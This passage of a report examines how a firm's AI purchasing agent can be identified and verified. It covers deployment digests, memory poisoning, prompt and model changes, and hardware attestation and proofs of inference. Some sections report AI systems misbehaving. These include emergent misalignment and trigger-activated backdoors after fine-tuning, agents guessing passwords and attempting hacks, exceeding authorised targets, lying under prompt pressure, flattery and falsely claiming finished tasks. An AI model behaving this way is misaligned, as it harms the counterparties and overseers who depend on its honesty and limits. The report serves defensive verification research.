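All three designs sensibly leave memory out of the identifier. The pump firm's agent records a new price or delivery time after almost every deal, so a digest that included its memory might go out of date within minutes.

*Episodic-to-Semantic Consolidation Without Identity Drift* (2026) makes the same choice explicit. The agent's identity is the SHA-256 hash of a frozen manifest with a fixed set of fields. The agent keeps its log of events, and the general knowledge it distils from them, outside the manifest. The paper proves that no sequence of updates to this knowledge can change the identity hash, because the updates can't write to the manifest and the hash depends on nothing else.

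An identity that covers the whole deployment is stable by definition, but that gives a supplier little assurance. If someone plants a false note in the memory of a pump firm's agent saying that the firm's bearing supplier has changed bank accounts, the agent may send the next payment to a thief while its identity hash stays the same.

One response is to limit what memory can do and include the limits in the digest. The scaffold could accept only numbers for prices and delivery times, with no free text, and a safeguard could require a person to approve any new bank account. The bearing maker could then check the scaffold and the safeguard without reading the memory. Otsuka and colleagues describe a policy language, MAPL, that could express some of these limits. A MAPL policy specifies which tools an agent may use, in what order and under what conditions, and the system checks each action before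 the agent takes it.

The firm could also hash the memory at the start of each negotiation and sign the result separately from the digest. This wouldn't help the bearing maker predict anything, but after a dispute it would help an investigator establish what was in the agent's memory when the negotiation began. Text that the agent retrieves during a task, such as a web page, could go into the same signed record.

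The strictest limit is to give the agent no memory and let it use only approved sources. This would make the agent easier to vouch for, but it could not retain information such as which suppliers deliver late.

### Parts that change behind a fixed name

A digest can cover only what the operator can hash, and much of a modern agent runs on other companies' machines. In *Identity Is More Than Recall*, the researchers published SHA-256 hashes of their own code, but for the hosted models they could record only the names they had used to request them. They had no verified match between those names and publicly available models, and they had not kept the services' default sampling settings. They warn that the same names may not give the same behaviour in future. A firm less interested in reproducibility will probably know even less about the hosted models it uses.

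Remote tools raise the same problem. Zhou hashes the code of an open-source tool, but for a closed one the certificate can include only a hash of the public description (its name, version, and input and output formats). The supplier could rewrite everything behind that description and the hash would still match. Grigor and colleagues assume that outside services behave as specified, and focus on proving what the operator's own machine did with the replies. This approach is reasonable for many of today's agents, since the operator controls the prompts and the code around the model, but the counterparty still has to trust the vendor.

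The usual remedy is to pin versions. The pump firm would request a specific, dated release of the model instead of the latest one and include the release's name in the digest. The vendor could also commit to the release by publishing its weight hash. Pinning works only while the vendor keeps that release available, and the firm would miss later improvements and security fixes. The firm can pin the catalogue search tool's software but not its results, because the agent needs current prices. Showing that the pinned release is the one answering takes hardware attestation or other proof.

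### A new name every week

Suppose the bearing maker used the digest as the agent's name and kept a separate record for each digest. If the pump firm edited its prompt every week and placed about four orders between edits, each record would stop at about four deals. Under the Beta(1, 9) model used earlier, the predicted failure rate would fall only from 10% to 1/14, or about 7%, before the next edit reset it. That is far above the 0.5% predicted after a long record. The firm would always be a newcomer, and would presumably keep facing the dues that Friedman and Resnick describe. It might also delay a useful security fix to avoid losing its record.

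The remedy is to give the agent a name that is separate from the digest. *TessIndex* (2026), an identity system for agents, gives each agent a fixed, random 96-bit identifier and stores a hash of the agent's changeable description on a blockchain. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) keeps a "fingerprint" of the model hash, version and configuration separate from the agent's key-based identifier. A regulator could then require version 2.1 in a particular market, and an agent whose fingerprint listed a test release of version 3.0 would be in breach. This check depends on the fingerprint being accurate, and an operator who secretly changed the version would have an incentive to leave the old one in the record.

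If the agent had a lasting name and a history of digests, the bearing maker would see one customer with a year of good orders and fifty-two edits. It would still have to decide how much to rely on the old record after each edit.

Frequent edits also create work. Zhou estimates that an agent with ten tools, each updated weekly, needs about 520 certificate operations a year, and calls this negligible because each takes under 100 microseconds of computer time. But Zhou's rules also require a person or organisation to approve every change to an agent's tools, and at five minutes each, 520 approvals would take about 43 hours. Zhou suggests certificates that renew automatically and accept a range of versions, such as any 2.x release of a search tool. This saves most of the work, but the agent can then switch to a version that nobody at the firm has reviewed.

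### Proving something about a secret prompt

The pump firm has good reason to keep its prompt from suppliers. If the prompt tells the agent to pay up to 12 per bearing, a supplier who reads it is unlikely to offer 10. Grigor and colleagues make privacy a main requirement of their design because a verifier may follow the rules and still try to learn the operator's prompts or passwords.

Someone can sometimes work out a secret text from its published hash. If the bearing maker knew the firm's standard prompt but not the maximum price, it could hash the prompt with every plausible price until the result matched the published hash, which would take a computer seconds. The firm can prevent this by adding a long random number, called a salt, to each part before hashing it. It reveals the salt only when it reveals that part.

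With salts in place, the firm can safely disclose some branches of the tree and hide others. The bearing maker might ask to see the branches for the ordering tool and for the safeguard that requires a person to approve large orders, but not the bargaining instructions. For certificates, Zhou uses BBS+, a type of signature that lets the holder reveal some signed fields and prove facts about others. An agent could prove that its model is on an approved list without revealing which model it is. In Zhou's tests, a proof revealing 6 of 16 fields took about 15 milliseconds to create and 14 to verify. That is roughly 142 times as long as an ordinary check, but still too short to notice in a negotiation.

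Selective disclosure lets the operator choose what to show, so a supplier should also consider what remains hidden. A prompt could instruct the agent to dispute every invoice, and no proof about the ordering tool would reveal it. An independent auditor could read the prompt in confidence and sign a statement tied to its hash, for example that it contains no instruction to delay payment. The statement would lapse with the next edit, so a firm that edits its prompt weekly would need either a new audit each week or a prompt split into a stable part, with the rules that matter to suppliers, and a private part, with that week's prices. The auditor would also have to check that the private part couldn't override the stable one.

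## How much does behaviour change when each part of an agent changes?

A history of digests would show the bearing maker that the pump firm had edited its agent fifty-two times, but not whether any edit mattered. To judge that, the bearing maker needs to know roughly how much each kind of change usually alters behaviour. Researchers and AI companies have measured this for most of an agent's parts, though usually for other purposes. Some of the largest effects are on capability, meaning what an agent can do. A supplier cares at least as much about trustworthiness, meaning what the agent does when cheating or cutting corners would be easier.

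### Fine-tuning on a narrow task

In the best-known experiment on trustworthiness, Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks (*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, 2026). In each task, a user asked for help with a program, and the reply was code with a security flaw and no warning about it. After fine-tuning, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks.

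They then asked the model eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another copy of GPT-4o scored the answers for harm, and the researchers discarded incoherent ones. In 20% of cases, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, such as claims that AIs should enslave humans or praise for Nazi ideology. The original model gave none. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate after fine-tuning was about 50%. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

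In the control experiments, a model fine-tuned in the same way on secure code did not become broadly misaligned. Neither did a model fine-tuned on the same insecure code in examples where the user had explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Each fine-tuned model would have a new weight hash, but no one could tell the dangerous model from the harmless ones by their hashes.

Betley and colleagues infer that the intent behind the training examples matters more than their content. If so, fine-tuning on the pump firm's past orders should be harmless as long as the orders were honest. It would be riskier if the firm's buyers had habitually invented rival quotes to push prices down. A few dishonest orders would probably not cause broad misalignment, since in one follow-up study it appeared only when at least 75% of the coding examples were insecure.

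A good record after the fine-tuning gives only limited reassurance. Betley and colleagues also produced models that misbehaved only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a particular word. If one in 500 of the bearing maker's orders contained the trigger, there would be an 82% chance that none of the next hundred did.

Later studies suggest that emergent misalignment is real but far from universal. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, where fine-tuning on insecure code raised the score on a deception test by 23.1 percentage points. It also tested 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. Only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned in both training runs, and six never did. Models that started out better aligned tended to deteriorate more, so a good safety score before fine-tuning does not predict a good one afterwards.

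The effect also depends on seemingly minor details. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few examples of good behaviour at first seemed to correct a misaligned model almost immediately. The researchers later traced most of this to a difference in response length in their training data. After evening out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

Repairs can be incomplete too. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a study of three mitigations that developers use in production. All three reduced the rate of misalignment, but the remaining misalignment appeared in particular contexts, including some harmless prompts, so a supplier could easily miss it.

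None of these experiments involved buying or selling. Betley and colleagues acknowledge that their questions may not predict whether a model would cause harm in practice, and a model that gives alarming answers to those questions may still order the right number of bearings.

### Changing the system prompt

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone edited the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. According to the xAI statement in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), the edit told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. For several hours Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, even when a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics.

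xAI called the edit unauthorised. It also said that the company's review process for prompt changes had failed to stop it, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports. xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident in February, and it has since published Grok's prompts, according to The Decoder (2025). A weight hash would not have changed at any point. A digest computed from the live prompt would have changed at 3:15, and an automatic comparison with the last approved version could have alerted xAI within minutes.

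In July, Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI responded by removing a directive from its instructions. The removal suggests that xAI blamed the directive, but it wasn't a controlled test. Neither incident comes with a count of the replies that went wrong, so they show that a prompt edit can change behaviour drastically, but not how large the change usually is.

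Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a more careful comparison, using harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Anthropic tested each model without a system prompt, and again on its claude.ai website, where the system prompt includes safety instructions. The table gives the share of requests for which the model's response helped with the harm.

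| Model | No system prompt | With the claude.ai prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% |

The system prompt cut Fable 5.1's failures by a factor of about 11, a bigger difference than between any two models in the same column. Replacing Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 raised the failure rate by 2.27 percentage points without a system prompt, but by only 0.01 with one. Opus 5 did better than Fable 5.1 without the prompt and worse with it, so a supplier who knew only that an agent had switched between these two models could not tell whether it had become safer.

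Anthropic ran and graded the test itself, and safety instructions would be expected to improve a safety score. The test also compared a long prompt with no prompt, whereas the pump firm usually edits a line or two. Raising the agent's spending limit would probably have little effect on how it responds to a request for illegal drugs, but might well affect the orders it places.

A prompt can also make a model less honest. On MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict its own stated beliefs under pressure, Mythos 5.1 was less honest than other recent Claude models. Anthropic found that it was more willing to make a false claim, such as that the moon landing was faked, when the system prompt asked for it and the harm seemed low. An operator who wanted its agent to bluff suppliers might therefore only need to edit the prompt.

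Prompts and fine-tuning also interact. Betley and colleagues' insecure-code version of GPT-4o gave more misaligned answers when the system prompt told it to answer in JSON, a data format. Asking for answers as Python code brought out misalignment even in models that had shown none on the plain questions. The bearing maker's systems may well require orders in JSON, so a test in ordinary prose could underestimate the risk.

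### Changing the scaffold or its settings

The most striking measurement of a scaffold's effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by the ARC Prize Foundation in which an agent plays unfamiliar puzzle games and has to discover the rules and the goal without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize in September 2026, reports how OpenAI's flagship model performed in two scaffolds, which ARC Prize calls harnesses.

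In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation when it is about to exceed the available space. Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter.

Those two scores come from different settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts. The full results allow a fairer comparison:

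| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

Changing the reasoning effort moved the score by up to 45 points in the Standard harness but by only about 3 in the Provider Adapter. This is partly because scores in the Provider Adapter were so close to 100% that they had little room to rise. Even so, a supplier who knew that the pump firm had lowered its agent's reasoning effort would also need to know the scaffold to predict the effect.

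People can easily attribute a scaffold's effect to the model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The lower score came from the Standard harness. The new model was certainly better, but part of the difference between the scores came from the scaffold.

OpenAI had already studied the effect on GPT-5.6 Sol in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which describes two faults in the official set-up. The set-up discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time, and it dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the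 amount of text the model produced to about a sixth. OpenAI naturally prefers settings that raise its models' scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra point in the same direction.

All of these scores measure capability, so they don't show whether either scaffold makes an agent more honest. To a supplier, though, some losses of capability look much like unreliability. If the pump firm's scaffold dropped the oldest messages in a long negotiation, the agent might forget a delivery date it had agreed at the start.

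A new tool can also lead to behaviour that the agent never had a chance to show before. Anthropic gave its models computer tasks that began at a login screen, without supplying a password. Every Claude model tested tried to guess the login details in every run, and Mythos 5.1 attempted more serious hacks in about 20% of runs. Anthropic found that some of its training tasks had rewarded such behaviour. Someone who had only seen the same model write emails would have had no evidence of the habit. Similarly, the bearing maker's year of good orders predates the payment tool, so it is little evidence of how the agent will handle money.

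### One model with two sets of safeguards

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Anthropic sells them under different names because they have different safeguards. Fable is available to the public, while only vetted people and organisations have direct access to Mythos.

Fable's cybersecurity safeguards use a probe of the model's internal activity to flag any conversation that appears to concern cybersecurity. A separate AI model then helps decide whether to block it. On most interfaces, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, takes over when the safeguards flag a request.

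The difference in capability between Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 is large. In one Anthropic test, Mythos 5.1 turned crashes found in an old version of the Firefox browser into working attacks in 245 of 250 attempts, with its safeguards switched off and without some of the browser's usual defences. Anthropic did not publish scores for Fable 5.1 on its cyber tests. Fable's safeguards fired so consistently during them that Anthropic considers its performance nearly identical to that of Opus 4.8. An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, tried for about 74 hours, using more than 6,500 requests, to get a working attack out of Fable 5.1 alone, without success.

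Both products would have the same weight hash. When Fable hands a request to Opus 4.8, the hash is misleading, because it correctly identifies Fable's weights but a different model wrote the answer. A deployment digest that covered the fallback model as well as the safeguards could show that such handoffs are possible.

The switch can also affect trustworthiness. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it expected them to be similarly aligned because they shared an underlying model. It tested the 5.1 versions in about 720 simulated scenarios with the safeguards in place. Switching to other models made Fable's behaviour slightly worse on several measures, because those models were less aligned. They were also less capable of helping with anything dangerous.

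A model's safeguards can also change while its name stays the same. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, reports that Fable 5's original system card described safeguards against helping to develop frontier AI models. These would have altered a user's prompt or steered the model's internal activity without telling the user. After a strong public reaction, Anthropic abandoned them within 48 hours. It replaced them with a safeguard that switches to an Opus model, according to the changelog in its revised system card. A customer could not have told from the name "Fable 5" which safeguards were in force.

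An agent that orders bearings will rarely trigger a cybersecurity filter. The pump firm's rule that a person must approve large orders probably matters more to its suppliers, and none of these tests measures that kind of safeguard.

### New versions under an old name

A model's behaviour can change substantially while its name stays the same. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on seven kinds of task. GPT-3.5 became more accurate at telling prime numbers from composite ones, but GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, partly because it had become less responsive to requests to reason step by step. An operator whose prompt relied on such requests could have lost much of their benefit without changing anything.

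Updates can change a model's manner as well as its ability. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model excessively flattering. The model kept the same name throughout.

OpenAI has more recently compared two versions on a measure closer to trustworthiness. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, it built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will exceed its permissions. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in production, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But OpenAI designed the test in response to one incident and ran it on its own models, and Sol might do better than Astra on a different test of the same tendency.

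A single score can also hide changes in opposite directions. In Anthropic's simulated scenarios, Mythos 5.1 showed less misaligned behaviour overall than Mythos 5, and it was less likely to claim falsely that it had finished a task. It was also less honest under pressure and, without a system prompt, more likely to help with harmful requests. Whether such an update is better for the bearing maker depends on which of these behaviours its orders prompt.

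### Moving to another host

The pump firm's move to a cheaper host changes two things at once, because the new host runs different software and stores the weights at lower precision. OpenAI's experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol gives some idea of how much the software could affect behaviour, since changing two settings almost tripled the score with the same weights. If one host kept a model's reasoning between requests and another discarded it, an agent might perform very differently on the two, even though both advertised the same model.

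The effect of precision is harder to determine. The cosine similarity of 0.998 described earlier compares the weights of Mistral-7B and its compressed copy, not their answers. A small average change in the weights could leave most answers intact but spoil a few where the model was close to choosing a different answer.

Separating the effect of precision from the effect of the host would require comparing both levels of precision on one host, then comparing several hosts at the same precision. For a purchasing agent, a useful measure would be the share of orders with the right part number and quantity in the right fields. General knowledge tests could easily miss an increase in malformed orders from one in a thousand to one in a hundred.

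### The same declared identity on three models

An operator may replace the model but keep the document that describes the agent's name, history and values. *Identity Is More Than Recall* tests how much of an identity like this depends on the model. The researchers wrote 16 synthetic profiles and installed each one on GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Sol. They gave every combination 32 questions or tasks, and GPT-6 Astra graded the 1,536 responses.

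The three models were fairly similar at remembering who they were supposed to be. They differed much more when they had to act on the profile's values, for instance by choosing between two lawful options that the profile ranked differently. On the first eight profiles, the average scores were:

| What the tasks tested | Luna | Terra | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling the identity | 75.9% | 71.4% | 77.7% |
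| Acting on it | 56.2% | 56.8% | 79.7% |
| Resisting attempts to change it | 57.0% | 55.5% | 65.6% |
| Handling authorised updates | 85.2% | 61.7% | 89.1% |

The gap between the best and worst model was about 6 points for recall and 23 for behaviour. On the other eight profiles, it was about 2 points for recall and 28 for behaviour. After a change of model, an agent could therefore still give its suppliers the right name and history but make noticeably different decisions.

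Even an agent's description of itself depended on small details of its set-up. In a follow-up with Luna, the researchers changed only the labels for the agent's software in its startup text, and the share of self-descriptions that included the agent's full name rose from one in eight to seven in eight. The bearing maker would learn little about the model behind an agent by asking the agent who it is.

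The scores are uncertain. When Claude Opus 5 graded the responses to the first eight profiles, it gave an average overall score 12.5 points lower than Astra's, nearly half the largest gap in the table (27.4 points). The researchers also took only one response per task from each combination. All three models came from OpenAI, and no agent moved from one model to another.

### Why the effects can't be ranked

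None of these studies changes each part of one agent in turn and measures the same behaviour each time. A 20-point fall on a puzzle benchmark can't be compared with a 20-point rise in misaligned answers, and neither can be compared with a number of unpaid invoices. The two comparisons that varied more than one thing, Anthropic's of models and system prompts and ARC Prize's of scaffolds and reasoning effort, both found that the effect of one change depended heavily on the other.

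This means a proper experiment needs a lot of trials. By the usual statistical standards, reliably distinguishing a 1% failure rate from a 2% one takes about 2,300 simulated purchases with each version of an agent. If the pump firm had an old and a new version of each of six parts, there would be 64 possible combinations, and testing them all would take nearly 150,000 purchases. The firm would need far fewer if the effects of changing each part simply added up, but the evidence so far suggests that they often don't.

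The table below lists the main measurements. Its last two columns assume that the operator reports honestly, that the vendor publishes its weight hashes, and that the digest covers every part of the agent, including settings and fallback models.

| Change | Size of effect | What it measures | Would the weight hash show it? | Would the deployment digest show it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code | Misaligned answers rose from 0% to 20% | Trustworthiness | Yes, unless the change is in a separate adapter | Yes |
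| Fine-tuning GPT-4o on secure code | No similar misalignment | Trustworthiness | Yes, unless the change is in a separate adapter | Yes |
| Adding the claude.ai system prompt to Fable 5.1 | Help with harmful requests fell from 5.33% to 0.47% | Trustworthiness | No | Yes |
| Editing Grok's system prompt in May 2025 | Off-topic political replies for several hours; nobody published a rate | Trustworthiness | No | Yes |
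| Adding a tool | No before-and-after measurement | Neither | No | Yes |
| Running GPT-6 Astra in a different scaffold | Best puzzle score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% | Capability | No | Yes |
| Changing two settings for GPT-5.6 Sol | Puzzle score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% | Capability | No | Yes |
| Using Fable 5.1's safeguards instead of Mythos 5.1's | From 98% success at building Firefox attacks to roughly the level of Opus 4.8, by Anthropic's estimate | Mostly capability | No | Yes |
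| Updating GPT-4 between March and June 2023 | Accuracy on prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% | Capability | Yes, if the weights changed | Yes |
| Replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra | Exceeding the authorised target fell from 48% to 0% | Trustworthiness | Yes | Yes |
| Running one declared identity on different models | Scores for acting on it ranged from 56% to 80% | Consistency with declared values | Yes | Yes |
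| Storing the weights at lower precision | Not measured in any of these studies | Neither | Yes | Yes |

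## Can a counterparty check that the claimed model or configuration is the one answering?

A weight hash or deployment digest reveals a change only if someone computes it from the running software. The pump firm could register the digest of a carefully audited agent and then let a cheaper one bargain with the bearing maker, and every signature on the credential would still be valid.

The firm rents its model, so it could also be a victim. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes how a routing service could secretly substitute a cheaper model, or an attacker could tamper with the text on its way to the customer. A more innocent substitution could happen when a host under heavy load sends requests to a different version of the model, as Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*

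Evidence about what is running can come from the hardware, from a cryptographic proof of the calculation, or from statistical tests on the answers.

### Hardware attestation

Some processors can run a program in encrypted memory that the machine's owner can't read or alter by ordinary means. Engineers call this a trusted execution environment, or TEE. The processor can also sign a description of the code it has loaded, which gives a stranger evidence of what is running. If the pump firm ran its agent in a TEE, a check would go roughly like this:

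1. When the protected machine starts, the processor hashes the code it loads. The resulting hash is the measurement.
2. The measurement usually covers only what is in memory at the start, so the measured code loads the remaining parts, such as the system prompt and tool definitions, and hashes them into a deployment digest.
3. The code creates a new pair of keys for the session. The private key never leaves the encrypted memory.
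4. The bearing maker sends a fresh random number as a challenge.
5. The processor signs a report containing the measurement and a hash of the challenge, the session's public key and the digest. It signs with a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified.
6. The bearing maker checks the certificate, the signature and the challenge, and compares the measurement and digest with the values it expects. From then on it accepts only messages signed with the session key.

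The challenge stops the firm from reusing last month's report. The session key stops it from forwarding the challenge to a machine running the claimed system, returning that machine's report, and having a different program write the orders.

The bearing maker also has to know which measurement to expect. If the firm publishes its code, anyone can compute the measurement, and *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's TEE technology, lists a free tool for doing so. If the code is private, an auditor could read it and vouch for the measurement. Code that matches the expected measurement can still be unsafe, and a TEE doesn't stop prompt injection.

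Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), so the GPU needs a protected mode and a signed report of its own. The protected mode usually slows the model only slightly. On NVIDIA's H100, *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) measured a 4–8% loss of throughput, which shrank as the inputs and batches grew. On the newer B200, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured a loss of about 1–3% with a well-configured system, but 30–40% with standard inference software. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which publishes attestation software, so the lower figure would benefit from independent confirmation.

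*EnclaveX* (2026) traces much of the performance loss in confidential mode to extra copying between protected and unprotected memory. The loss is greatest for short inputs processed a few at a time, so a host that serves thousands of customers together would lose less than a pump firm that rented a GPU for its purchasing agent alone. The host may still need extra capacity, because in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) the larger model reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests in confidential mode.

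### Limits of trusted hardware

An attested program can still pass its requests to an unattested model. If only the pump firm's scaffold runs in a TEE, the bearing maker can verify the prompt and the tools, but the host could answer with any model. Binding Agent ID has the same gap. The scaffold could close it by requiring an attestation report from the host's machine and stopping if there isn't one. The bearing maker could confirm from the scaffold's code that this happens in every session. This works only if the host offers attestation, which the pump firm can't force it to do.

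Trusted hardware is also vulnerable to people who can open the machine. In 2025, researchers published two practical attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that extract secrets from protected memory. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), both require someone to install a device in the machine, and only a hardware change would remove the underlying weakness. An attacker who extracted a signing key could produce valid reports for software that wasn't running.

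The party with physical access to the machine is often the one the counterparty has reason to doubt. A report from a computer in the pump firm's own office is therefore weaker evidence than the same report from a guarded data centre, where the firm would have to get past another company's staff to reach the machine. But the report doesn't by itself show where the machine is. *TEE Anchor* proposes having organisations endorse machines, and *Proof of Cloud* (2025) aims to give assurance about the data centre where a confidential virtual machine runs. Under such schemes, the technical check depends partly on a company's reputation, much as the operator anchor does.

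### Proofs of inference

A proof of inference lets someone check a model's calculation without repeating it. Multiplying matrices, which is most of what a language model does, provides a simple example. Suppose a host claims that the product of matrices A and B is C. A checker can pick a random vector r and test whether

A(Br) = Cr.

For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, computing the product in the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications, while this test takes about 50 million. A false C will almost never pass if the numbers in r come from a large enough range. Proof systems for language models extend this idea to the whole calculation. They also derive the random choices from hashes, so the host can produce a proof on its own and anyone can check it later. The host fixes the weights in advance by publishing a commitment, a fingerprint that plays the same role as a weight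 hash.

The calculation can be proved only if it has one exact answer. Ordinary inference rounds its numbers, and the rounding can depend on the software and on how many requests the host processes together. A tiny rounding difference may change one token (a word or part of a word), which may change every later token. Current systems therefore prove the calculation for a version of the model that uses only whole numbers.

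*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses arithmetic that starts again from zero at about 2.1 billion, like a clock passing twelve, because small numbers are fast to process. A cheat could shift a value by exactly that amount and the equations would still hold. To prevent this, Sable also proves that the values at each step stay within set limits.

These systems have improved quickly. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) still described zero-knowledge proofs as infeasible for large models. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). On 2 November, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that handles the same model at about 110 tokens per second.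 The table compares it with Sable, using figures from Solberg and from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token | Qwen2.5-32B, with 32 billion parameters, all active |
| Proving speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens per second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, or about 44 per second |
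| Cost compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times the GPU time | 41 to 50 times the time |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Size of a proof | 18.8 MB | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | 19 seconds on one core |
| Keeps the weights secret | Yes | No |

The overhead multiples aren't directly comparable, because FlashProve's baseline is vLLM, a widely used inference program, while Sable's is Solberg's own whole-number engine. Attestable, a start-up, claims 53 to 77 tokens per second on another model, but Infobae notes that the company hasn't published its code. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* says Attestable calls its benchmarks alpha results.

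A valid proof may cover less than a customer assumes. FlashProve checks only one token by default, according to Solberg, while Sable covers the whole reply, including any random sampling and where the reply stops. FlashProve can also check every token of a stored reply, but under a looser rule that allows some departures from the model's top-ranked token. Ticong explains in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the customer must also get the commitment from someone other than the host. Otherwise, a host could commit to a cheap model, give it an expensive model's name and still produce a valid proof for every answer.

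The whole-number version is a slightly different model from the ordinary one. Ticong reports that when Anthropic compared 192 ordinary replies with FlashProve's version, none matched that version's most likely token at every position. Solberg cites disagreement at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions on two sets of texts. If disagreements were independent, a 100-token reply would have less than a one in a thousand chance of matching throughout, so a mismatch isn't evidence of fraud. A host that wants exact proofs has to serve the whole-number version. For Sable, the most likely token matched the ordinary model's at 86.3% of positions, although two Qwen3 models' scores on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics changed by no more than 1.7 points. Neither test covers tasks like bargaining over bearings.

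The prompt is a more serious obstacle for the bearing maker. To check a Sable or FlashProve proof, the bearing maker would need to see the prompt, which includes the firm's maximum price. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) aims to prove replies while hiding the prompt, using the ordinary arithmetic that commercial hosts use. The main test took 450 seconds of GPU time on a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. Even such a proof wouldn't cover the scaffold, which could alter the order after the model had written it.

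If the prompt weren't secret, the cost might be acceptable. Solberg estimates that proving a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents. A negotiation with twenty such requests would cost about $1.28 to prove, take about half an hour on one GPU and produce about 2.8 GB of proofs. In the earlier worked example, knowing that the agent was unchanged reduced the expected loss on each deal from 240 to 50 when no money was recoverable. A proof of the model alone would save less, because someone could still have changed the prompt or the tools.

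The customer must also trust the software that checks the proof. Anthropic's team used Lean, a program for verifying mathematics, to prove the security of FlashProve's protocol. The fast checker meant for daily use has no such guarantee, though it agreed with a slower checker written in Lean on every test proof. Sable suits only models whose weights are already public, because each proof reveals a little about the calculation. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a closed model's weights.

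Faster methods give less certainty. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the host commits to all the model's intermediate values and reveals only those along a path through the network. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking about 12, whereas an older full proof system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove an inference by a 7-billion-parameter model. But because the check covers only a sample, it can miss tampering with a small part of the calculation. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the host sends compact hashes of intermediate values, which tolerate small rounding differences. The checker needs its own copy of the model to verify the hashes, so an auditor would have to check a closed model.

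### Statistical tests on the answers

A customer can also test a host without its cooperation, by sending it prompts and comparing the answers with those of the claimed model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, did this for 31 hosted versions of four Llama models, whose weights Meta had published. Their test measures the distance between two sets of answers:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)].

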